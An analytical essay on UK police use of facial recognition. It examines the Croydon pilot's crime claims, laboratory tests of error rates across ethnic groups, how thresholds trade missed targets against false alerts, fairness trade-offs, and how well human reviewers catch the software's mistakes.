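In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police fixed 15 cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of the main shopping street. Staff watched the feeds remotely, which freed the vans for use elsewhere, and switched the cameras on only when officers were in the street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, during which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras. The system wrongly flagged one person, whom officers spoke to briefly and let go.

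The arrest figures are consistent with the force's log, which lists 89 Croydon arrests from January to March. That leaves 84 for the previous three months. Adding the 19 arrests from the first two January dates to those 84 gives 103, the total in Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), published on 19 January.

The force's claim about crime is much harder to check. It says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. In January it had claimed a fall of 12%, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*.

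The cameras could plausibly have done this. Of the offences linked to the arrests, 61% took place in Croydon, and the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* reports that three quarters of the people arrested in the early months live there. If some of them were prolific offenders, locking them up would prevent some crime. News of the cameras may also have kept other offenders away.

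But the announcement gives no figures for similar places without fixed cameras. If crime in comparable town centres fell by 8% over the same period, the pilot could account for at most 2.5 percentage points of the fall in Croydon, and if it fell by 12%, the pilot might account for none of it. Croydon was also a crime hotspot when the force chose it, and places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve afterwards even if nobody does anything.

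Inside Croydon reports that the fixed cameras followed two years of temporary deployments, and the force says it chose the site partly because those had gone well. Comparing crime with the year before therefore compares two ways of using face recognition, rather than use with no use. This could make the fixed cameras look less effective than they are, if the temporary deployments had already reduced crime.

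The force also did not publish the number of crimes behind the percentages. If 300 crimes fell to 268, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in ten. If 1,000 fell to 895, the probability would be about one in a hundred. Crimes also come in clusters, such as one gang's run of thefts, so chance produces larger swings than these figures imply. The 21% fall needs extra caution because the force picked it out as the biggest reduction, and the largest of several changes is more likely to be partly due to luck.

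At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or a little over 2% of those six months. They could have cut crime by a tenth only if their effect lasted long after officers had switched them off. A lasting effect is possible, but it could equally have come from putting many officers on one street two dozen times.

British Transport Police also reported less crime during its station trial, although its cameras had not found a single listed person. It attributed the fall to broader policing and the presence of more officers. The Metropolitan Police drew a different conclusion from a similar fall in Croydon. Lindsey Chiswick cited it as showing why face recognition is such a powerful tool, and the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* used the pilot's results to support cameras across London's West End.

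That expansion would be a good opportunity for a randomised trial. The force could draw lots to decide which hotspots get officers with cameras, which get officers without them, and which keep ordinary policing. Comparing the first two groups would show what the cameras add, and comparing the last two would show what effect the officers have. Before starting, the force would need to fix the boundaries of each area and the crimes to be counted. It should count crime at all hours, and in the surrounding streets too, in case offenders move there. If every site will eventually get cameras, the force could draw lots for the order and compare the early sites with those still waiting.

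An easier check would use only police records, comparing monthly crime counts for the Croydon site with those for several similar town centres over a few years. This would show whether Croydon departed from the usual pattern when the cameras were introduced. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reported in *England* (June 2026) that the force had not released its full evaluation. In response to a freedom of information request, the force told Statewatch that its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the pilot.

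## Laboratory tests of police algorithms: thresholds and groups

London's street cameras wrongly flag about one passer-by in 300,000. But each deployment uses only one threshold, and nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The National Physical Laboratory can measure both false alerts and missed matches at any threshold, because it replays footage of volunteers whose identities it knows. It also knows their ethnicity, sex and age, so its tests are the best available evidence on whether error rates differ between groups.

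### 401 volunteers in a real crowd

In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent its 401 volunteers into the crowds at five police deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Most were actors and extras from agencies, and the under-18s were police cadets. The volunteers made ten walks each among an estimated 132,000 other people, and staff scanned a barcode on their lanyards at every pass.

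The National Physical Laboratory kept the video and can run it through any company's software. In March 2026 it published the results for Apollo 4, a live face recognition product from Corsight. The evaluators compared the footage with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people, in equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. They ran the comparison once with the volunteers' photographs added to the watchlist, so any walk without a correct alert was a miss, and once without them, so any alert on a volunteer was false. They ignored alerts on the rest of the crowd, because nobody knew who those people were.

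The list was about ten times as long as the ones police use in London. With a short list, 4,000 walks would have produced hardly any false alerts to count. The false alert rate is roughly proportional to the length of the list, so the laboratory divides its measured rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000 images.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | False alert rate, 180,000 images | False alert rate, 18,000 images |
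|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | none seen | below 1 in 20,000 |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's software. Each company scales its scores differently, so this threshold is not comparable to 0.55 on the NEC software that London uses.

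The detection rates are probably higher than a force would get in practice. Staff photographed the volunteers on the day they walked, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. They also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, detection at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84% on one day at Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

### The price of a higher threshold

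Suppose a million people pass the cameras, the watchlist has 18,000 images, and one person in 1,500 is a target, which is roughly the rate at which London's cameras find people. That makes about 667 targets. The last column gives the number of false alerts the operator avoids for each true alert lost by raising the threshold from the one in the row above.

| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | False alerts avoided per true alert lost |
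|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 625 | 1,200 | 34% | |
| 50 | 611 | 520 | 54% | 48 |
| 55 | 595 | 175 | 77% | 22 |
| 60 | 578 | 50 | 92% | 7 |
| 63 | 554 | under 50 | over 92% | 2 at most |

Raising the threshold directly from 45 to 55 avoids about 34 false alerts for each true alert lost, while raising it from 55 to 60 avoids only about seven. Each step lowers detection by two or three points, but fewer false alerts remain to be removed as the threshold rises.

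Choosing a threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody writes one down. An operator who stays at 45 when 55 is available accepts 34 more false alerts for each extra target found, which implies that a miss is at least 34 times as bad as a false alert. An operator who chooses 55 over both 50 and 60 implies a ratio between 7 and 22. The stadium managers who thought a missed hooligan was 20 times as bad as a needless stop would therefore choose 55.

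They would choose differently in another place. If only one passer-by in 15,000 were a target, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher, and the managers should raise the threshold to at least 60. If the watchlist had 1,800 images and the crowd contained the same number of targets, the figures would be ten times lower, and the managers should stay at 45. A force that uses one threshold everywhere therefore values an innocent person's time differently in each place, probably without meaning to.

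The figure of seven is uncertain because it depends on five false alerts that disappeared when the threshold rose from 55 to 60. The laboratory also found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alert rate. At that rate, the change from 55 to 60 avoids about six false alerts per true alert lost, which is reasonably close to seven.

### Who gets the false alerts

At the lower thresholds, the errors fell very unequally. These are the false alert rates with the full list of 180,000 images:

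| Group | Volunteers | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| Black men | 51 | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0 |
| Asian women | 53 | 0.75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian men | 45 | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% | 0 |
| White women | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White men | 86 | 0.23% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 45, the false alert rate for white people of both sexes was 0.12%, about a fortieth of the rate for black women. Black women made up 15% of the volunteers and, going by these rates, had about 30 of the 48 false alerts. The software was no worse at recognising black faces. At 55 it detected 94% of the black men and 86% of the white men on the list, though that difference could be chance, partly because more black volunteers came on the day with the best detection.

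The laboratory judged the differences in false alert rate between groups significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55. The three volunteers with false alerts at 55 were a black woman, a black man and an Asian man. The published rates imply that in ten walks the woman had five of the seven false alerts at 55, and both of those that remained at 60.

With three people, almost no pattern can be statistically significant. If false alerts had nothing to do with ethnicity, three volunteers picked at random would include no white person about one time in five. Chance would have become an unlikely explanation only if all three had been black, which would happen about 2% of the time. **"Not statistically significant" here means that there were too few errors to compare, not that the groups had equal rates.**

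The share of false alerts falling on black volunteers did not shrink as the threshold rose. Black people made up 28% of the volunteers but received 39 of 48 false alerts at 45, 19 of 21 at 50, six of seven at 55 and two of two at 60. The later figures are weak evidence because one woman accounts for so many of these alerts, but they give no reason to think the disparity goes away at a higher threshold. A higher threshold does reduce the number of people affected, which matters more to those people than the ratio does.

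The laboratory calls the software equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups is too small to matter, which it judges by the College of Policing's guideline of one false alert in 1,000. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 images, the estimated rate for black women is one in 375, so the system fails. With 1,800 images the rate is one in 3,700 and the system passes, although the ratio between black women's rate and other people's is the same. The standard is defensible, but a reader who sees "equitable" in a headline will probably think the rates are equal.

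Dividing by ten gives the right average, but it also hides what would happen to the woman with five alerts. If a single photograph on the long list caused all of them, a list a tenth as long would have a one in ten chance of including it. If it did, the system would still flag her on about half her walks. Otherwise, it would never flag her.

### The NEC software and a volunteer who resembled five people

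The laboratory had already used the same volunteers and footage to test the NEC software that the London and South Wales forces use. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) counted the people who had false alerts rather than the number of alerts. This is a better basis for comparing groups, since a volunteer with several false alerts counts only once. The watchlist had 178,000 images.

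| Threshold | Detection rate | Volunteers with a false alert | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers took 29% of the walks but made up two thirds of those falsely flagged at a threshold of 0.56, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike Corsight's software, NEC's flagged men and women about equally. False alert rates showed no difference between population groups only at thresholds of 0.60 and above, where six people or fewer had false alerts, although POST summarises the test as showing no difference in performance between groups.

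The table also gives information missing from London's published record. The 89% detection rate that commentators usually quote was measured at a threshold of 0.60, with looser settings for deciding which faces in the video are clear enough to compare. The Metropolitan Police now use 0.64, where the laboratory measured 79% with the stricter settings. If that rate held in the street, the roughly 2,860 true alerts in the force's log for January to October 2026 would imply that listed people walked past without an alert about 760 times. The estimate would be somewhat lower with the looser settings.

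One volunteer's photographs scored above 0.6 against five different people in the custody images. Mansfield could not find a reason, and noted that in any biometric system a few people tend to have more false matches than others. In both the NEC and the Corsight test, the last volunteer still causing false alerts as the threshold rose was a black woman in her twenties, quite possibly the same one.

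Close relatives can also cause false alerts. A pair of identical twins among the volunteers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as high as two pictures of the same person often score. The software never confused them, because both were on the watchlist and each matched their own picture better. If only one had been on it, the other would have caused an alert at any threshold police use. A pair of fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers, but some siblings must score nearly as high as identical twins. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the Metropolitan Police's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist.

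The make-up of the watchlist can change which group has the most false alerts. Wrong matches are usually between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a black woman is more likely to be wrongly matched if the list has many black women on it. Mansfield estimated the rates at a threshold of 0.56 for two imaginary lists based on the two forces' arrest figures. On a London list of 10,000 images, the rate was about one in 920 for black women and one in 5,800 for white men. On a South Wales list of 1,000 images, white men had the highest rate, at one in 32,000, compared with one in 84,000 for black men. The South Wales figure for white men rests on very few matches, but the mechanism is clear enough. A force therefore cannot learn from a laboratory test with a balanced list how its own list will affect different groups.

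### The algorithm behind the police database

Police forces across the UK search the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. These retrospective searches return the custody photographs most similar to a picture of an unknown suspect. A wrong match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the picture.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of this software with still photographs of the same volunteers. When the volunteer was in a database of 180,000 images, the software ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But when the person is not in the database, the software will still return the most similar faces unless a threshold excludes them.

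| Threshold | Detection rate | False match rate, all | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search with a photo of a black woman who was not in the database had a one in ten chance of matching her to somebody else. For black men the rate was 0.4%. The disparities here were large enough to be significant even in a test of this size, including the one between people over 42 (0.1%) and those in their twenties (5.2%). Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test, but the software then found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people who were in the database.

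The real database also holds far more faces than the one in the test: more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, or about 90 times as many. If the false match rate at first grew in proportion to the size of the database, the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly one search in six. This assumes a similar mix of faces and equally good pictures, but a still from a shop camera is usually worse than a posed photograph.

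The laboratory also asked how much of the imbalance comes from the algorithm and how much from whose pictures officers submit. It calculated which groups the top wrong matches would come from at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of pictures from each group, 37% would be black women and 4% white men. With pictures in proportion to arrests in England and Wales, 9% would be black women and 29% white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

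That is right about the make-up of the matches, but it does not show that the algorithm is unbiased. In the arrest figures, black women are 1% of the people and white men are 69%. Black women's share of the wrong matches would therefore still be about nine times their share of the searches, while white men's would be less than half of theirs.

Some police forces have shown that they would rather have wrong leads than miss suspects. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one that they knew to be biased. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 produces about twenty extra wrong leads for each extra right one, if half of the searches are for people who are in the database. An investigator with an unsolved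 assault may well find that acceptable, but the harm falls on the people wrongly identified, who at the lower threshold are disproportionately black and Asian.

The software is old, and Cognitec says that later versions, up to 5.9, have greatly reduced the bias, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product (quoted in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office says it is confident that police training and procedures protect the public from the bias, and asks the police inspectorate to check. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful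 Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage.

### Eight out of ten in London

The BBC reports that eight of London's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people, but that the Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is correct depends on a number missing from the force's announcement: the share of black people among the three million faces scanned. If the system were equally likely to flag anyone by mistake, the chance that k of ten false alerts fall on black people would follow the binomial formula, with s for that share:

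chance of k = (number of ways to choose k from 10) × s^k × (1 − s)^(10 − k)

Adding the results for eight, nine and ten gives the chance of an imbalance at least this large. The last column shows how many times more often the system flagged a black passer-by than anyone else, if the share is right.

| Share of black people among those scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten | Ratio of false alert rates |
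|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 13,000 | 16 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 9 |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 |
| 60% | 17% | 3 |

By the usual 5% standard, the force is right only if about half or more of the people its cameras scanned were black, which seems unlikely. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) gives the share of black residents in three areas where the cameras were used in 2024, and the highest is 40%, in Thornton Heath in Croydon. Garbett wants the cameras stopped and was choosing places with large black populations.

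Many of the faces came from Westminster, a quite different area. The force scanned more than a million people there in 2025, in 34 deployments at places such as the West End and Covent Garden, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is about a third of the year's total. If 15% of the people in Westminster's crowds were black, and 40% of people elsewhere, the overall share would be about 32%, and at least eight out of ten people would be black by chance about one time in 400.

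These shares are guesses, and the people who walk down a high street are not a perfect sample of those who live nearby. Still, the force's statement is too reassuring. The sample is small, so the size of the disparity is very uncertain, but results this lopsided can be enough to show that a disparity exists. Recording the ethnicity of a few thousand passers-by at each type of site would largely settle the question.

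If 30% of the faces were those of black people, about one in 118,000 of those faces led to a false alert, compared with one in 1.1 million for everyone else. The cause could be the algorithm, a watchlist with many young black men on it, or both. Whatever the cause, the number of people harmed is small. The laboratory test's 4,000 walks were too few to reveal errors as rare as London's, so the test neither supports nor contradicts the street figures.

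### Where the cameras stand

If two groups of the same size have the same false alert rate, the group that passes the cameras more often will tend to have more false alerts. For example, two groups of 100,000 people might both have a false alert rate of one in 315,000 passes. If each person in one group passes the cameras five times a year and each person in the other passes 50 times, the groups would have about 1.6 and 16 false alerts a year, respectively.

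More than half of London's deployments in 2024 took place in areas where the share of black residents was above the London average, according to a London Assembly page. Counting deployments somewhat exaggerates these areas' exposure, since the cameras scan far more people in a day in Westminster than in a suburb. But someone who shops in Thornton Heath may pass the cameras every week, while a tourist in Covent Garden may pass them only once.

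The Metropolitan Police say that sending the cameras to places with more crime makes those communities safer. People in these areas are also more likely to be victims, so they stand to gain most from the arrests. But the same reasoning would justify almost any amount of scanning unless someone sets a limit.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court, arguing that it let officers put cameras in almost any busy part of London. They lost in April 2026. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court's summary of the ruling, explains that the police must choose crime hotspots from crime data, intelligence and operational experience, and that the number of people passing is not a criterion. The judges were deciding whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants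 did not sue under the law that requires public bodies to consider equality, and the judges were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful. So the ruling leaves open whether the scanning is fairly distributed.

### Why the groups cannot be equal in every way

If the share of targets differs between two groups, no imperfect system can have the same detection rate, false alert rate and precision for both.

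The proof takes a few lines. With b, d and f again standing for the base rate, the detection rate and the false alert rate, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

precision / (1 − precision) = (d / f) × (b / (1 − b))

If d and f are the same for both groups, so is d / f. The odds that an alert is true then differ exactly as b / (1 − b) does, and precision must differ too. Solving for f gives the opposite case:

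f = d × (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − precision) / precision)

If both groups have the same precision and the same detection rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false alert rate. The only ways out are equal base rates or a system that never raises a false alert. (A system that detects nobody also escapes, uselessly.)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a related one for risk scores at about the same time. Both papers responded to an argument over the scores that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The company that sold the scores replied that a high score meant about the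 same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both were right, because recorded reoffending was higher among the black defendants.

Suppose one in 750 passers-by in one group is on a camera system's watchlist, compared with one in 3,000 in another, and the system has the Corsight rates for a threshold of 55 and 18,000 images. If those rates are the same for both groups, 87% of alerts are correct in the first group and 63% in the second, so an officer who acts on an alert is much more likely to stop the wrong person in the second group. To raise that group's precision to 87% without detecting fewer of its targets, the system would need to cut the group's false alert rate to about one in 23,000. An innocent person in the first group would then be four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

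Someone has to choose which inequality between groups to allow. Precision matters more to the officer, as it did to the stadium steward, but there is a good argument for prioritising equal false alert rates in the street, because nearly everybody scanned there is innocent. Equal precision would also make an innocent person's risk of a false alert depend on how many people in her group the police have chosen to list, and those choices reflect past policing as well as crime.

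Equalising false alert rates across groups also has drawbacks. A force could set a separate threshold for each group, but the software would then have to guess the race of everyone who walked past. The force could instead raise the threshold for everyone until the worst-affected group's rate was acceptable. In the Corsight test, raising the threshold from 50 to 55 cut the false alert rate for black women by about two thirds and lowered detection of the targets by 2.4 points. White volunteers already had no false alerts at 50, so white passers-by would bear the loss in detection without having fewer false stops.

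The conflict over precision matters less as errors become rarer. With the same two groups and London's false alert rate of one in 315,000, precision would be 99.7% in one and 98.9% in the other, a difference few officers would notice. Differences in exposure do not shrink in the same way, because neither formula includes how often a group is scanned. A system could come very close to equality on all three measures while police kept using the cameras on the same few high streets.

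## What happens after an alert: the human check

Operators usually respond to the problem of false alerts by pointing out that the software only suggests a match and a person decides what to do. According to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026), police forces that lobbied for a lower, less accurate threshold on the Police National Database argued that its bias posed little risk because human operators would make the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on how often people notice the software's mistakes and what they do about them.

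### 801 reviewers and the software's mistakes

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 volunteers, whom they had not trained to compare faces, on wrong matches made by commercial software. They ran photographs of about 2,100 people through four algorithms of similar accuracy, and for each one picked pairs of different people whose scores fell into three bands. Pairs in the loosest band would pass a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons but fail a threshold that allows one in 10,000. The strictest band lay between the thresholds for one in 100,000 and one in a million.

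Each volunteer used a tablet to judge 12 pairs from a single algorithm. Nine were wrong matches, three from each band, and the other three showed the same person on different days. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different people".

| Pairs shown | Share that reviewers took for the same person |
|---|---|
| Different people, loosest band | 8.5% |
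| Different people, middle band | about 10% |
| Different people, strictest band | 21% |
| Same person | 67% |

The volunteer reviewers caught most of the mistakes, about four in five even in the strictest band, and Edakoth and colleagues conclude that human review is worthwhile. But the reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the true pairs.

People checking the matches accepted more mistakes in the strictest band because raising the threshold removes the easy mistakes first and leaves the close lookalikes. At a loose setting, many of the wrong matches look only roughly alike, and most people reject those at a glance. People and software judge faces differently, but they agree often enough that a stranger who fools the software at a strict setting has a good chance of fooling the person checking the match.

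The researchers call this an unintended consequence of strict settings and warn that it increases the risk in police work. That is fair for each remaining alert, but fewer false matches get through in total. Moving from the loosest band to the strictest makes false matches about 100 times rarer and reviewers about two and a half times as likely to accept each one, so the number that gets past both the system and the reviewers falls about 40-fold.

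Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others. Based on the published sensitivity scores, they accepted about 17% of the mistakes in the strictest band from two algorithms and about 29% from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider this when choosing a product. However, each percentage is based on only three pairs of faces, so the difference may be due to those particular faces.

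The volunteers had some advantages over a police officer. The photographs were of passport quality, with even lighting and everyone facing the camera, and nobody told the volunteers what the algorithm had decided. The set of faces was also small. With 18,000 images on a watchlist, one false alert per 5,700 people is about one false match in 100 million comparisons, 100 times rarer than the rarest false matches in the study. The researchers expect people to do even worse at judging false matches that rare.

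In other ways the test was harder than real work. The true pairs were the lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold, and the study had only six of them, so the 67% is an unreliable estimate for ordinary true alerts. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different". Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers.

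### A million people, checked twice

Suppose a million people pass the cameras and 100 of them are targets. The system detects 89% of targets and raises one false alert per 5,700 people, as Corsight's software did in the laboratory at a threshold of 55. That gives 89 true alerts and 175 false ones, a precision of 34%.

If people like the volunteers check every alert and accept 67% of the true ones and 21% of the false ones, about 60 true alerts and 37 false ones remain. Precision rises to 62%, but the checkers also reject a third of the true alerts, so the system as a whole finds 60 of the 100 targets instead of 89.

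In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the reviewers' likelihood ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.21, or about 3.2, while the software's is about 5,100. A human check of this quality therefore adds some evidence, but very little compared with the software.

An operator could get the same precision with less effort by raising the threshold. At a threshold of 60, Corsight's software detected 86.7% of targets and raised one false alert per 20,000 people.

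| | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 55, no check | 89 | 175 | 34% |
| Threshold 55, then human check | 60 | 37 | 62% |
| Threshold 60, no check | 87 | 50 | 63% |

In this example, raising the threshold gives the same precision as the human check but loses only two or three true alerts, while the human check loses 29. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers because their true pairs were so hard, but the gap is large. This gap weakens the police forces' argument for a low threshold backed by human judgement.

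The human check removes about 138 false alerts and loses 29 true ones, so it is worth having only if missing a target is less than about five times as bad as acting on a false alert. The stadium managers who thought a missed hooligan was 20 times as bad as a two-minute stop would do better to act on every alert. An arrest does much more harm to an innocent person, so a check before an arrest would be worth having even if it lost many true alerts.

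The value of a human check also depends on how accurate the alerts are. The Metropolitan Police's log for January to October 2026 has about 2,860 true alerts and 17 false ones. Reviewers who performed like the volunteers would have caught about 13 of the 17 false alerts but rejected more than 900 true ones.

### When the thing to notice is rare

Checking also gets harder when the target is rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%.

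Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replied in 2007 that people in such experiments get used to answering "no" and press the button too quickly. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then ran the test with simulated baggage X-rays, and the misses persisted even when volunteers could correct themselves. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported a similar effect in radiologists. They slipped a set of mammograms, half showing cancer, into a clinic's ordinary work, where cancers are rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the set in the laboratory.

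The results for faces are mixed. Markus Bindemann and colleagues found in 2010 that people were no worse at noticing when two faces were different if such pairs were rare. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found in 2014 that people were much worse, even when they could correct their answers. Their photographs of the same person were taken about a year and a half apart on average, which makes their test more like comparing a passer-by with an old custody picture.

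Someone who reviews alerts sees only the small fraction of the crowd that the software has flagged. In the two-stage example, a third of the alerts are true, so neither true nor false alerts are rare. On London's streets, only about one alert in 170 is false. An average deployment there produces ten alerts, so an officer could work 17 deployments before seeing a false one.

The force's log shows that all 17 false alerts in 2026 led to a conversation in the street. If the log is right, the check on the pictures stopped none of the false alerts in nine months, which is consistent with what Wolfe's work would predict.

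### Leaning on the software's answer

Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's decision because earlier experiments had shown that seeing it sways people. In one, published in 2020, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin told some volunteers that a computer or another person had already judged a pair of faces to be the same or different. The volunteers' own ratings moved towards that judgement by a full step on the answer scale. They could still tell faces apart as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match if they had been told it was one.

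In the example, if seeing the software's verdict made reviewers more willing to accept alerts, they would keep more true alerts and more false ones. If they accepted 80% of the true alerts and their ability to tell faces apart stayed the same, they would accept about 34% of the false ones. That would leave 71 true alerts and 60 false ones, a precision of 54%.

Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow a machine's mistakes but does not remove it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 45%.

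The Metropolitan Police's early trials give a rough idea of how well officers check alerts in the street. Among the alerts Fussey and Murray analysed, officers rejected 16 after looking at the pictures and stopped 14 people whom the system had misidentified. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers accepted at least 47% of the false alerts (14 of 30). That is more than twice the volunteers' rate in the strictest band, although the trials used older software whose mistakes should have been easier to spot. The numbers are small, and some officers may have approached people to check an alert, since asking someone's name is quicker than studying a blurred picture.

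### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

A check can also fail after the person doing it has noticed that something is wrong, as it did when the Metropolitan Police's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother. According to the judgment by Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson, so the police were questioning the alleged victim.

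According to the judgment, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list. They questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he had shown them several identity documents.

South East Londoner cites research that compared European trials of the detection technology and found that under British law even a correct alert does not by itself give police reasonable suspicion, the standard they must meet to detain someone for questioning. In principle, people may therefore refuse to cooperate and walk away if the alert is the only reason for the stop. Few would feel free to do so with several officers around them, and refusing may also look suspicious.

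Thompson first challenged the policy that applied when officers stopped him. The force reviewed that policy and replaced it in September 2024, and in a settlement that December he withdrew this part of the claim in return for a payment. He and Silkie Carlo also challenged the new policy, but lost in April 2026. They had accepted that the police may use the cameras and did not argue that scanning crowds was disproportionate. Holgate and Farbey stress that the merits of the technology were not for the court to decide. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reports that the claimants planned to appeal.

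Wilding reports that during the hearing, the force's lawyer called misidentification "a vanishingly small problem". That is right when measured per face scanned, but the rate does not show what the officers did once they doubted a match. A rule requiring them to let someone go when they no longer believe the match would have helped Thompson more than better software.

### Searches that always find someone

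A retrospective search is harder to check than a live alert. According to POST, the software lists the most similar faces in the database, and an operator verifies a match before passing it to the investigators.

A live camera system raises no alert for nearly everyone who passes, so an alert is strong evidence that the person is on the watchlist. But if a database search always returns the closest faces, a list of names is no evidence that the culprit is in the database, because the search would have produced one either way. The base rate that matters is the share of searches in which the database contains the culprit's picture, and police usually don't know it.

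Suppose officers run 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the database in half of them, and the software always ranks him first when he is there. In the other 500, the top-ranked face belongs to an innocent lookalike. Reviewers who accept 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones would approve 335 culprits and 105 innocent people, so about a quarter of the people they approved would be innocent. If the culprit were in the database in only a fifth of the searches, 56% of the people they approved would be innocent.

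The 21% figure is probably too low here. Edakoth and colleagues drew their lookalikes from about 2,100 people, whereas the British database has more than 19 million custody images, according to Wilding. The closest stranger among millions will usually look much more like the suspect. An officer who sees a strong resemblance between the two pictures has therefore learned very little, since the software chose that face because of the resemblance.

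A threshold can leave the list empty, but 74% of 291,341 searches by UK police in the year to March 2026 produced at least one possible match. These figures come from the police inspectorate and are reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software.

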